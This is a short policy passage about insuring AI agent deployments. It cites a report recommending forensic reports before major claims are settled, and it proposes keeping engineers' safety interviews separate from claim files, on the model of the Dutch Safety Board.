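*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. If the same investigation is also used to improve safety, engineers could be less candid in interviews because they expect their answers to end up in a claim file. One solution is to share the signed record of the agents' actions but keep the interviews for a separate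 safety investigation, much as the Dutch Safety Board keeps its work apart from questions of guilt. Local law would determine whether a private company could keep those interviews out of court.
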